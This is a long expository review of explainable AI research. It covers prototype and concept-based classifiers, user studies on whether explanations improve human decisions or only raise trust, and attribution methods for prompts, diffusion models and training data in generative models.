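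The rival exemplar theory, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978, holds that people remember individual cases and compare a new one with many of them. A method that stores real images, as xDNN does, is closer to this theory, but it keeps only a small selection and classifies a new image by its single closest match. Neither theory was about explanation, so people might sort birds by resemblance without noticing and still prefer an explanation that mentions a feature such as the beak.

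### The Caltech-101 comparison

The strongest evidence that Zhou and Jiang offer for prototypes is a table of results on Caltech-101, a collection of 9,144 pictures in 102 categories. They conclude from it that an explainable method can rival the accuracy of deep learning. These are five of its nine rows:

| Method | Accuracy | Parameters | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpinalNet | 97.32% | 132.6 million | High |
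| xDNN | 94.31% | 4 per class | High |
| ResNet-50 | 90.39% | 23 million | Very low |
| VGG-16 | 90.32% | 138 million | Very low |
| Decision tree | 86.42% | about 5 rules per class | High |

Zhou and Jiang assigned the ratings in the last column themselves and give no criterion for them. SpinalNet's rating of "high" is the hardest to justify, because it has nearly as many parameters as VGG-16, which is rated "very low". *ProgressiveSpinalNet architecture for FC layers* (2021), which develops the design further, treats it as a replacement for a network's ordinary final layers and compares the versions by accuracy. Changing how the final layers are arranged gives a person no obvious way to interpret the millions of parameters in the layers before them.

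The entry for xDNN has a similar problem, because xDNN gets its descriptions of images from VGG-16. Fourteen of that network's sixteen layers have to run before xDNN can compare an image with its prototypes. The comparison is easy to follow, but it starts from 4,096 numbers that remain opaque. Angelov and Soares give the figure of "4 per class" for a set of road scenes with seven categories, not for Caltech-101, and it counts groups of merged prototypes.

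The accuracies are not strictly comparable. Angelov and Soares trained xDNN on 90% of the pictures, or about 80 per category on average, and took the results for rival methods from other publications. One rival's 91.44% comes from *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (2014), which used 30 training pictures per category, so some of xDNN's lead over it may be due to the extra pictures. Decision trees also score 86.42% in Zhou and Jiang's table but 54.42% in Angelov and Soares's. If the lower figure is right, decision trees, which people really can read from start to finish, are far less accurate than the opaque networks.

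xDNN comes from the same Lancaster research centre as Zhou and Jiang's survey and *XAI2Brain*. The newer survey is much more cautious about the comparison. It calls the table "purely illustrative" and the ratings qualitative, and warns that the results are not definitive evidence that such methods would work at the scale of today's large models. What remains is a narrower finding: on a small set of pictures, a simple comparison with examples can classify the activations of a large network accurately.

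### Whose concepts, and similar to whom?

Every method that uses named concepts depends on who chose the concepts. For knee X-rays the choice is easy to defend, since radiologists use the same signs to grade the disease. In other cases developers ask a language model for a list of concepts and let a second model judge which pictures contain them. As Park notes, the labels are only as reliable as that second model. A list that people can understand also leaves out any pattern that the model being explained uses but people have no word for.

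The examples a user collects can also mislead. When Kim and colleagues built a direction from pictures of "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes came first, probably because the CEOs wore suits. A high "CEO" score might therefore measure clothing. Bjøru and colleagues add that explanations can seem clearer when they fit people's expectations, so choosing concepts for clarity can favour those that confirm what the user already believed.

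Defenders of TCAV can reply that users are free to test concepts they do not expect to matter, and can easily check what a concept's direction has captured by sorting pictures along it, as Kim and colleagues did. Researchers can also look for internal features without starting from labels, though someone still has to name what they find.

Prototype models face a different objection. They base their output on resemblance, measured as a distance between activations, and two images can be close in that sense without looking alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* Small, deliberate alterations to a picture could make the network match a prototype to a part of the bird that looked nothing like it. Such alterations can fool most image networks, but the artefacts of ordinary JPEG compression, which people hardly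 notice, could also change ProtoPNet's similarities.

An explanation by prototype is faithful in one respect, because the similarity to the prototype is part of the network's calculation, whereas a Grad-CAM heatmap is computed afterwards by a separate formula. But the user sees only the two pictures, not the distance the network calculated between them. If the network matched them by colour and the user assumes it matched them by the shape of the beak, the user forms a false belief even though the explanation is faithful in this sense. ProtoPNet at least marks the matching region. With xDNN, a doctor who sees that a lung scan resembles one of 33 stored scans of COVID-19 patients has to guess how the two are similar. Angelov and Soares call their approach "clearly understandable to human users" but report no test with users.

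Sunnie Kim, Nicole Meister and colleagues (2022) ran such tests in *HIVE*, with nearly 1,000 participants and four methods, including ProtoPNet and Grad-CAM. Participants' judgements of which image parts looked alike differed from the prototype models' measures of similarity. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong outputs convincing. In another task, they saw explanations for four possible labels and identified the correct one about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They still preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without them only if it were between 6 and 11 percentage points more accurate.

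## Whether explanations help the people who get them

People can find an explanation convincing even when the output is wrong, as in the HIVE experiments. Whether explanations help therefore depends on what counts as help. Researchers have measured at least five outcomes as help, and people can improve on one while getting worse on another.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Liking an explanation | Ratings of satisfaction, or a choice between two explanations |
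| Feeling that one understands | Agreement with a statement such as "I understand how the model works" |
| Being able to predict the model | Share of new cases in which a person correctly says what the model will output |
| Relying on the model appropriately | Share of right recommendations that a person follows, and share of wrong ones that the person rejects |
| Deciding better | Share of the person's final decisions that are correct |

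Many studies also ask people how much they trust a model. Like ratings of liking and understanding, trust ratings measure opinion. They don't show whether people rely on the model appropriately, which means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Someone whose trust rises may follow more of the wrong advice as well as more of the right advice.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Explanations made people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on tests of that understanding, such as asking people to predict the model's outputs.

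### More trust and worse decisions

Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing 100 loans and is right about 80 of them. A loan officer makes the final decisions, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's trust in the model (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Right recommendations followed (out of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (out of 20) | 12 | 2 |
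| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 82 | 78 |

Without explanations, the officer is slightly more accurate than the model. When explanations are added, the officer trusts the model more, follows it in 94 cases instead of 78, and makes more mistakes than someone who always followed it. An experimenter who tested only the 80 cases where the model was right would miss this and report that explanations raised the officer's accuracy from 87.5% to 95%.

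The result also depends on the comparison. The officer with explanations might do better than an officer with no model, but that gain could come from the recommendations alone. Isolating the effect of the explanations requires a comparison group that gets the same recommendations without them.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database of scientific literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract with a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

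The true share of XAI papers with user studies must be higher than Suh and colleagues found. Their search looked for "human" or "user" just before words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so it could miss an abstract that mentioned only "a user study". *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Still, Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at only 7%.

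*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a narrower set of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method, 56% said they had evaluated faithfulness, and 11% included a user study. The percentages are approximate because they rely on a language model's reading of the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' on about 22 of the 25 that they checked by hand. The count excludes conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

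Many user studies are weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many asked little more than whether participants thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers they examined lacked features such as a comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation. A placebo explanation looks like a reason but carries no information, such as "The model refused this application after analysing the applicant's data." Without one, researchers cannot tell whether people respond to the content of an explanation or merely to getting one.

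Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used XAI methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, in 16 different versions. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only 10 because rigorous research supported it. Twenty-six said the methods had helped moderately or significantly, but 15 said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem, and only four had run a user study. Fifteen had compared explanations with what experts already knew. This tests whether an explanation is plausible, so a method that hides a model's odd behaviour may score well.

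### Over-reliance

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, is one of the best-known experiments on how people rely on AI advice. Participants answered questions from a law-school admission test or judged whether reviews were positive, with advice from a model about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's advice whether it was right or wrong.

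In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried to reduce over-reliance on AI by making people think before they accepted its advice. One version of their system asked participants for their own decision before showing the model's. Such designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and its explanation straight away, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so user satisfaction would have been a poor guide for choosing between them.

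A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people made better decisions with a model's advice and explanations than without any model. However, people who received explanations did no better than those who received only the model's advice.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The loss, about 0.23 standard deviations, came mainly from tasks that involved choosing between options, while tasks such as writing showed gains. Combinations tended to do well where people alone were better than the AI alone. Providing explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so few of them involved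 anything like today's language models.

A team can do worse than its better member even when the person relies on the AI sensibly. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the person and the AI may have nothing to gain from working together. If the loan officer would make mistakes on the same 20 applications as the model, explaining the model's output won't help unless the explanation reveals something new about those applicants. Researchers can see how much improvement was possible by using a statistical formula to combine the separate judgements of the person and the model.

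Steyvers and Kumar also describe experiments in which people made many decisions with an AI and adjusted their reliance well, based on their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its overall accuracy. Some managed this without feedback by checking the AI's answers to questions they were sure about. For a decision-maker who sees hundreds of cases, a record of when the model is right may therefore be more useful than its reasons.

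Some kinds of explanation seem to improve decisions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment by Valerie Chen and colleagues in which people predicted either a person's income or, from a short biography, their occupation. Similar past cases were the only kind of explanation that improved accuracy. On the income task, people who saw the model's advice with attribution scores were less accurate on average than people with no model. This supports explanation by examples, though the examples came from the data and were not part of how the model reached its output.

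Kenny and colleagues also report a study by Greta Warren and colleagues that tested whether people could learn to predict the outputs of a system that used a formula for blood alcohol. People who had trained with counterfactual explanations were right in 63.6% of new cases, compared with 61.4% for those given causal explanations and 59.0% for those given neither. The results favour counterfactuals, as the Alien Zoo games did, but the gain over neither is under five percentage points.

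### What recent studies measured

Language models can now write an explanation for almost any output, and people like the results. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about the clues they use to recognise fake product reviews, then instructed ChatGPT to classify reviews and explain its verdicts using the same kinds of clue. One explanation was that the reviewer described the product as both a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son. The alternative explanation highlighted words in the review using layer-wise relevance propagation.

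In the main study, 166 online participants compared the two explanations for six reviews, on a scale from −2 (word highlighting much better) to +2 (language much better). On average, participants preferred language on every measure, with scores of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. But satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, which suggests that participants were giving one general opinion several times rather than rating each quality separately.

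The study therefore measured how much participants liked the explanations and how well they felt they understood. For "decision support", participants rated whether they agreed that an explanation had helped, but the study didn't test whether they could tell fake reviews from real ones. ChatGPT had classified all the reviews correctly, so participants never had to reject a wrong verdict from it. The two explanations also came from different classifiers, and Naveed and colleagues designed the written one to follow people's reasoning rather than the classifier's. Its success shows that people prefer reasons they recognise, but not that they learned how either classifier works.

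In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 online participants seven XAI charts, including SHAP and LIME plots, once without a caption and once with one written by a language model. With captions, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used XAI tools gained most. The study did not test what participants had understood or ask them to make decisions, so of the five outcomes, it showed improvement only in felt understanding.

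Almost all of the increase in trust went along with the increase in felt understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the captions may have created only an illusion of understanding by sounding logical. The captions also went beyond explaining the charts, because the prompt called for any known improvements in accuracy. The caption for a heatmap of a circuit board included the claim that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That chart had the largest gain in felt understanding, but such a claim could raise trust in the prediction without explaining it.

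Julian Senoner and colleagues asked factory workers to inspect circuit boards with help from a model. Workers who saw heatmaps along with the model's scores were more accurate than those who saw only the scores, and they found 93% of the defects instead of 82%. The heatmap showed them where to look, so they could check the part themselves. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve decisions mainly when they let people verify a recommendation. Knowing that debt contributed −13.5 to a credit score does not help a loan officer do this, because it does not show whether the applicant will repay.

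Fact-checking offers a similar opportunity, because people can read the sources behind a verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to judge claims with the help of an AI system, and varied the type of explanation, the system's certainty and whether its advice was correct. Participants could open the evidence, and they relied on it in every condition. They opened it less often when they had a written explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. The researchers observed what people did to decide whether to rely on the AI, so this study comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance than either study of written explanations above. The results also suggest a risk, since people have less reason to open the evidence when a wrong explanation seems sound.

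The largest collection of human ratings is the PASTA dataset, which Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. Twenty-four people gave about 633,000 ratings to explanations that 20 methods produced for image classifiers. They rated whether an explanation matched how they would explain the label themselves, whether they could trust it, whether it was easy to understand, and how much it changed after someone altered the image. These ratings measure whether raters liked the explanations and found them plausible, but not whether they could predict a classifier's output or notice its mistakes.

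The raters preferred heatmaps to explanations that listed concepts on all but one question. This fits poorly with the view that XAI should move from features to concepts because people think in concepts. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may simply take less effort to read. The result also seems at odds with the fake-review study, where participants disliked highlighting. But a highlighted dog is a recognisable reason for the label "dog", whereas highlighting "great" explains little because the word can appear in a real review as easily as in a fake one.

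### Starting from the user's question

Researchers in human-computer interaction have argued for years that XAI works in the wrong order, and that designers should find out who needs an explanation, what they want to know and where they will use it before choosing a method. Prominent members of this human-centred school include Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl, Vera Liao and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan.

Ehsan and Riedl began by training a program on human explanations so that it could describe an AI agent's actions in plain English. In The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan recounts how a later project changed their aim. A company had built a system to help security analysts find firewall ports that colleagues had forgotten to close. The system was accurate and explained its recommendations, but hardly anyone used it. The company assumed the system needed better explanations.

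Ehsan interviewed and observed the analysts, and found that they feared being blamed if the system was wrong. They also had no way to contest its advice. They wanted to know how colleagues had handled similar recommendations, and why. When Ehsan's team added this information, use of the system rose sharply. The case shows that people may need information that no analysis of the model can supply. However, greater use does not mean that the analysts relied on the system appropriately, and analysts who can see one another's choices may also copy one another's mistakes.

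In 2020, Liao and colleagues turned the approach into a practical bank of questions that users ask about AI, such as "Why not a different output?" and "What would happen if this changed?" Each question calls for a kind of explanation. A refused borrower who asks what to change needs a counterfactual, while an auditor who asks how the lender treats applicants in general needs a global explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Vaughan, argue in their survey that researchers should state whom each proposed method serves and what it should enable those people to do.

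Some work in this tradition puts too little weight on faithfulness to the model. Naveed and colleagues write that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to make sense of an output. That is true, but a person who has to catch the model's errors also needs to know what the model did. The researchers recognise the danger of persuasive explanations with no basis in the model, and propose judging explanations by how well they fit both the model and the evidence about the case, though their own experiment tested neither kind of fit.

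In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman makes the same demand more precisely. She wants researchers to specify a decision, the information available and a score for each result before they test an explanation. An ideal reasoner who already had the application and the model's output would learn nothing from attribution scores, because a program computes them from the model and the application. Attribution scores can help only people, who overlook or misjudge information.

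Hullman and two co-authors therefore recommend first calculating how much decisions could improve. Suppose that approving every loan would be right in 78 cases out of 100, and that an ideal reasoner who studied each application would be right in 80. Studying the applications could then add at most two correct decisions per 100, so an experiment with these loans would reveal little about any explanation. If the possible gain is large and people still do no better, the explanation is more likely to be the problem.

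Miller went further in 2023 and proposed that decision aids should stop making recommendations. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, he argues that giving people a recommendation and a justification for it encourages them either to accept it or to ignore it. Under his alternative, "evaluative AI", the user chooses which options to consider, and the system presents evidence for and against each. A doctor who suspects pneumonia would see the findings for and against it, and could then check heart failure in the same way.

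In 2024, Thao Le, Miller and colleagues compared giving people evidence for and against each option with giving them a recommendation and an explanation. Participants who received the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI, but they also rejected good advice slightly more often. The approach takes more effort, and users could look only for evidence that supports their first guess. It also depends on faithfulness, because the evidence comes from a model that may have learned a misleading pattern.

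### AI models as stand-ins for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Kenny and colleagues tested whether AI models could take the participants' place. They adapted five published studies, including the ones on blood alcohol and income, and gave the tasks to 14 models that can process both text and images. They compared how the models and the human participants ranked the explanations. The average correlation was 0.65, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

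Kenny and colleagues compare rankings because a model can get the order right even if its scores are wrong. In the blood-alcohol study, people were 2.2 percentage points more accurate with counterfactual than with causal explanations. A model is certain to reproduce that order only if its errors for the two conditions differ by less than 2.2 points, which is demanding because the effect is so small.

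The average correlation is also less impressive than it looks. Three of the five studies had only three conditions to rank, which allows six possible orders, and a random order has a correlation of 0.5 or more half the time. In the study where health workers used explanations to improve a model, two recent versions of Claude scored −0.5, and the results for several other models were too uncertain to distinguish from a reversed ranking. Kenny and colleagues treat the human rankings as fixed, although some differences between human groups were small.

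Agreement was highest, averaging 0.76, for a study that measured persuasion by asking people how likely they were to watch a recommended film. The three studies that tested learning or performance had only three conditions each, so there is the least evidence for using stand-ins to measure the outcomes that matter most.

Models that stand in for people are less useful in tests of reliance when they already know the answer, because they cannot show whether an explanation would lead a less knowledgeable person to accept a wrong one. On the occupation task, the models were so accurate without advice that explanations could help them only a little, and Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main results. The problem will grow as models improve, unless researchers find tasks that are as hard for the models as for the people they represent.

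Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a network on the PASTA ratings to predict how people would rate new explanations. The network could save the cost of collecting more ratings, but a developer who used it to improve a method would be optimising for what 24 people found clear and convincing. Kenny and colleagues recommend their own stand-ins for choosing which explanations to try first, and do not expect them to replace user tests.

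## Why generative models are harder to explain

The lender's model returns a single number, which an explanation can divide among the applicant's features. A generative model returns a text or a picture. Suppose a refused applicant gives a language model the lender's letter and asks how long is left to appeal. The model writes: "You have 30 days to appeal." Someone who asks why could mean any of these questions:

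- Why "30" and not "60"?
- Which part of the letter did the "30" depend on?
- Would the model have written "30" without the letter?
- Which training documents taught the model about 30-day deadlines?
- Why this sentence, and not "The deadline is a month away"?
- What shows that 30 days is correct?

The last question is about the world, and a document that answers it may have had no effect on the model. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) adopts two terms for this difference. *Contributive* attribution means finding what influenced the output, while *corroborative* attribution means finding a source that supports it, as a citation does.

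Generative models are also harder to explain because their output depends partly on chance. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and what it has written so far, and a program usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. If "30" has a probability of 0.7 and "60" has 0.2, about one run in five will produce "60". An explanation can account for the 0.2, but not for why "60" was picked in a particular run, because the pick was random. Each pick then affects everything the model writes after it. For example, the next token, "days", may be almost certain mainly because the model has just written a number.

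### Scoring the words of a prompt

A whole response does have one number that an explanation could divide up, namely its probability:

P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The probability of a generated reply is the probability of its exact wording, so "You have 30 days" and "You've got thirty days" count as different outputs. A word in the prompt can get a high attribution score because it made the reply more formal, even if it had no effect on the 30-day deadline. Explaining only the token "30" largely avoids this problem.

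The simplest way to score a word in the prompt is occlusion, which means hiding the word and measuring how the probability changes. But deleting a word may leave an ungrammatical prompt. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead average over all the words that could have stood in its place:

score = log [ P(response | prompt) / Σ P(w | rest of prompt) · P(response | prompt with w) ]

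where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Suppose only "appeal" and "complain" fit the applicant's question, and both are equally likely. If the response has a probability of 0.8 after "appeal" and 0.2 after "complain", the average is 0.5, and "appeal" scores log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. A negative score means that other words would have made the response more likely.

Shilpika and colleagues tried this on eight small models and seven prompts. One model gave a muddled answer to a prompt that labelled its text "Passage". The token "age" in that label had a negative score, and one token the model preferred in its place was "entence", apparently a piece of "Sentence". When the researchers changed the whole label to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent.

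Gradient methods need far fewer runs of the model. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) start from the direction in the final activations that favours a chosen output token. They trace it back through the network to score every token of the prompt, using one forward and one backward pass. To test the scores, they erased the highest-scoring tokens, which should make the correct answer much less likely, and then kept only those tokens, which should preserve it. The table shows the second result minus the first for Llama-3.1-8B, so higher is better.

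| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Plain gradients did worse than random scores on two of the three tasks. Average attention did surprisingly well, given the doubts about attention as an explanation, and nearly matched the new method on questions about a passage. The test shares a weakness with other erasure tests, because a prompt with most of its tokens blanked out is unlike the model's training data.

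In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue that gradients miss words that affect the output only when they change a lot. Their method combines three measurements: how attention carries information from a word to the output token, how sharply the output curves as the word's representation changes, and how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens shift when the word is masked. In one test, they joined part of a story to a science passage and asked a question that only the passage answered. On all four models tested, their method favoured the passage more strongly than nine other methods did.

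That is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. Two other language models marked which words held the answer, so a method does well on the test by giving high scores to the words a reader would expect. The test results are also hard to interpret. The paper defines each one as the difference between two shares of a total of 1, yet the reported values go up to 5.10.

### When the model already knows what the prompt says

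People who ask a model about documents usually want to know which passage an answer came from, not which word. Occlusion can fail here if two passages say the same thing. Suppose the letter and a leaflet both mention 30 days. The probability of "30" is 0.9 with either or both, and 0.3 with neither. Removing one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Shapley values also count the cases where the other passage is absent, and give each passage 0.3. To avoid trying every combination, the ContextCite method runs the model on random selections of passages and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does.

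Shapley values do not help when the model has already learned the duplicated information in training. If the training data included the lender's website, the probability of "30" might be 0.88 with neither document. That leaves 0.02 to divide, so each document gets 0.01, although both state the answer. A user could easily conclude that the letter is irrelevant.

Trinh and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They trained three models further on a set of cybersecurity texts and then asked them multiple-choice questions. Each question came with six passages, three from those texts and three from texts left out of the extra training. They ranked the passages with four attribution methods, including ContextCite, before and after the extra training. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. They also used the attribution scores to predict which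 passages the models had already seen. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Trinh and colleagues call the changed rankings unfaithful because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after training. But if the model no longer needs the passage, a low score correctly indicates that removing it would not change the output, and is wrong only as a measure of support. The source test also depended on rules that Trinh and colleagues devised for methods never meant to identify sources.

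Replacing information can reveal more than removing it. If the applicant changes the letter to say 14 days and the model still writes "30", the letter does not determine the answer. If the model writes "14", it follows the letter when the two sources conflict, but this doesn't show how much each source contributed when they agreed.

### How a picture emerges from noise

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by removing noise from them. For Flux, one such model, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, give the mixture used in training as

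noisy value = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

where t runs from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise. If a value in the picture is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.5, the noisy value is 0.2. The network receives the noisy values, t and a caption, and learns to estimate the noise. With a correct estimate of −0.4, a program can recover the original: (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.8. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of perhaps 50 steps, while the prompt guides the estimates.

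The starting noise is random, and different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. If the prompt asks for a dog on a beach, the prompt may not explain why the dog is on the left.

In many diffusion models, people can inspect how much each region of the picture draws on each word of the prompt. For each region, the words have weights that add up to 1. If a region's weights are 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "beach" and 0.1 for "a", a map for "dog" shows 0.7 there. A method called DAAM combines such maps across the network's layers and steps. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats these maps as useful evidence of how a prompt's influence spreads over the image, but warns that they are not exact outlines of objects.

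These maps cover only words in the prompt, and adding a word would change the picture. Helbling and colleagues avoid this by using extra words that receive information from the image but don't affect it. A user can then ask where the "sky" is in a picture whose prompt never mentioned one. The resulting maps outlined objects better than those of 11 other methods, including DAAM and Grad-CAM, on a standard set of 4,276 images. But these were real photographs with outlines drawn in advance, rather than images the network had generated. The test therefore shows that the network's activations contain the location of a dog, but it doesn't show that the word "dog" caused the network to draw one there.

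In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) changed the activations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to test their causal effects. They used sparse autoencoders to find internal features in the model, and labelled each feature by the objects that appeared where it was active. From the first step alone, these features roughly predicted where objects would end up, even though the model's estimate of the final picture showed nothing recognisable. The overlap between the predicted and actual areas was about 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match.

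What an intervention could change depended on the step:

| Stage | Moving an object | Changing the style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Works | Changes the layout instead |
| Middle | Fails, with some distortion | Works |
| Final | Fails | Alters only fine texture |

Explaining a picture's layout requires examining the early steps of generation, while explaining its cartoon style requires examining the middle ones. The main demonstrations covered three objects (a bee, a book and a dog) and three styles, in an old model. Repositioning objects also required strong interventions, probably because information can bypass the altered layer. Tinaz and colleagues expect other diffusion models to behave similarly but did not test any. *TIDE* (2025) extends sparse autoencoders to newer, transformer-based diffusion models.

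Researchers were already finding and changing internal features before diffusion models, when the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for units whose activity coincided with a type of object, such as trees. They then switched those units off or on and measured whether the trees disappeared or appeared. They also improved images by switching off units that caused visible flaws.

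Users of neural radiance fields, which reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from photographs, mostly need to know which parts of the scene appear in the photographs and which the network has filled in. Maps of the network's uncertainty can help with that.

### Tracing an output to its training data

Data attribution asks which training examples shaped an output. The direct method is to remove one example, train the model again and see whether the output changes. That takes one full training run per example, which is impossible with billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula for a training example z and an output z′ as

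influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is low when the model assigns a text a high probability, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, which describes how the training loss curves as the parameters change. Suppose a model has two parameters, the output's gradient is (2, 1), and H has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A document with a gradient of (1, 1) has an influence of 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/1 = 2, so training on it made the output more likely. A document with a gradient of (−1, 0) has an influence of −1, so training on it made the output less likely.

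For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion times a billion entries, so every practical method approximates it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does.

Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether three such approximations find the right training sentences. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They considered only the outputs that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential training sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. With one approximation on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one part.

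Those single mentions might not be mistakes. The Wikipedia model learned about 660 of the facts that its training data supported. The second model trained without any detected sentence that linked the two names, and in many cases without sentences that mentioned either one, but it still missed only 261 of those facts. Some linking sentences may have escaped the filter, but the model may also have inferred some facts from related text or guessed a common answer. In such cases, no particular sentence may have taught the model the fact.

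In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by training a model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. When one document taught each fact, the attribution method TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, fewer than 10% of those documents appeared in TRAK's top 50.

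Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the usual score averages over every token. The standard loss makes this worse because it multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token from a fact the model has learned well, with p = 0.99, counts for a hundredth of its full weight. They removed this factor and averaged only each document's highest-scoring tokens. The share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

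They also ran a removal test on a separate set of real facts. After they deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 40% with the corrected loss, compared with 8% before the correction.

In the tests with invented facts, a 1990s search formula that only matches words did well throughout, partly because each function had a unique name. The formula doesn't use the model, so it can only find documents that support an answer. In these tests, those documents were the only possible source of the answer, but when an ordinary fact appears in thousands of documents, one that supports it may not be where the model learned it.

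### Are generative models opaque in principle?

*XAI2Brain* describes GANs as "largely behaviorally interpretable but mechanistically opaque". Bau and colleagues had already weakened that claim in 2018 by identifying units inside a GAN that controlled particular objects. *XAI2Brain* also questions whether the steps of a diffusion model contain stable, meaningful representations. Work by Tinaz and colleagues partly supports this doubt, since they trained a separate autoencoder for each stage they studied. But they found information at each stage that people could interpret and, at the right time, use to change the image.

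Some obstacles come from scale. Nobody can compute exact Shapley values for every word of a long prompt, or retrain a large model once per document. Approximations take less computation, but the most convincing check on data attribution is still to retrain the model. Retraining was feasible in the studies above only because the models were small or the additional training was brief, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

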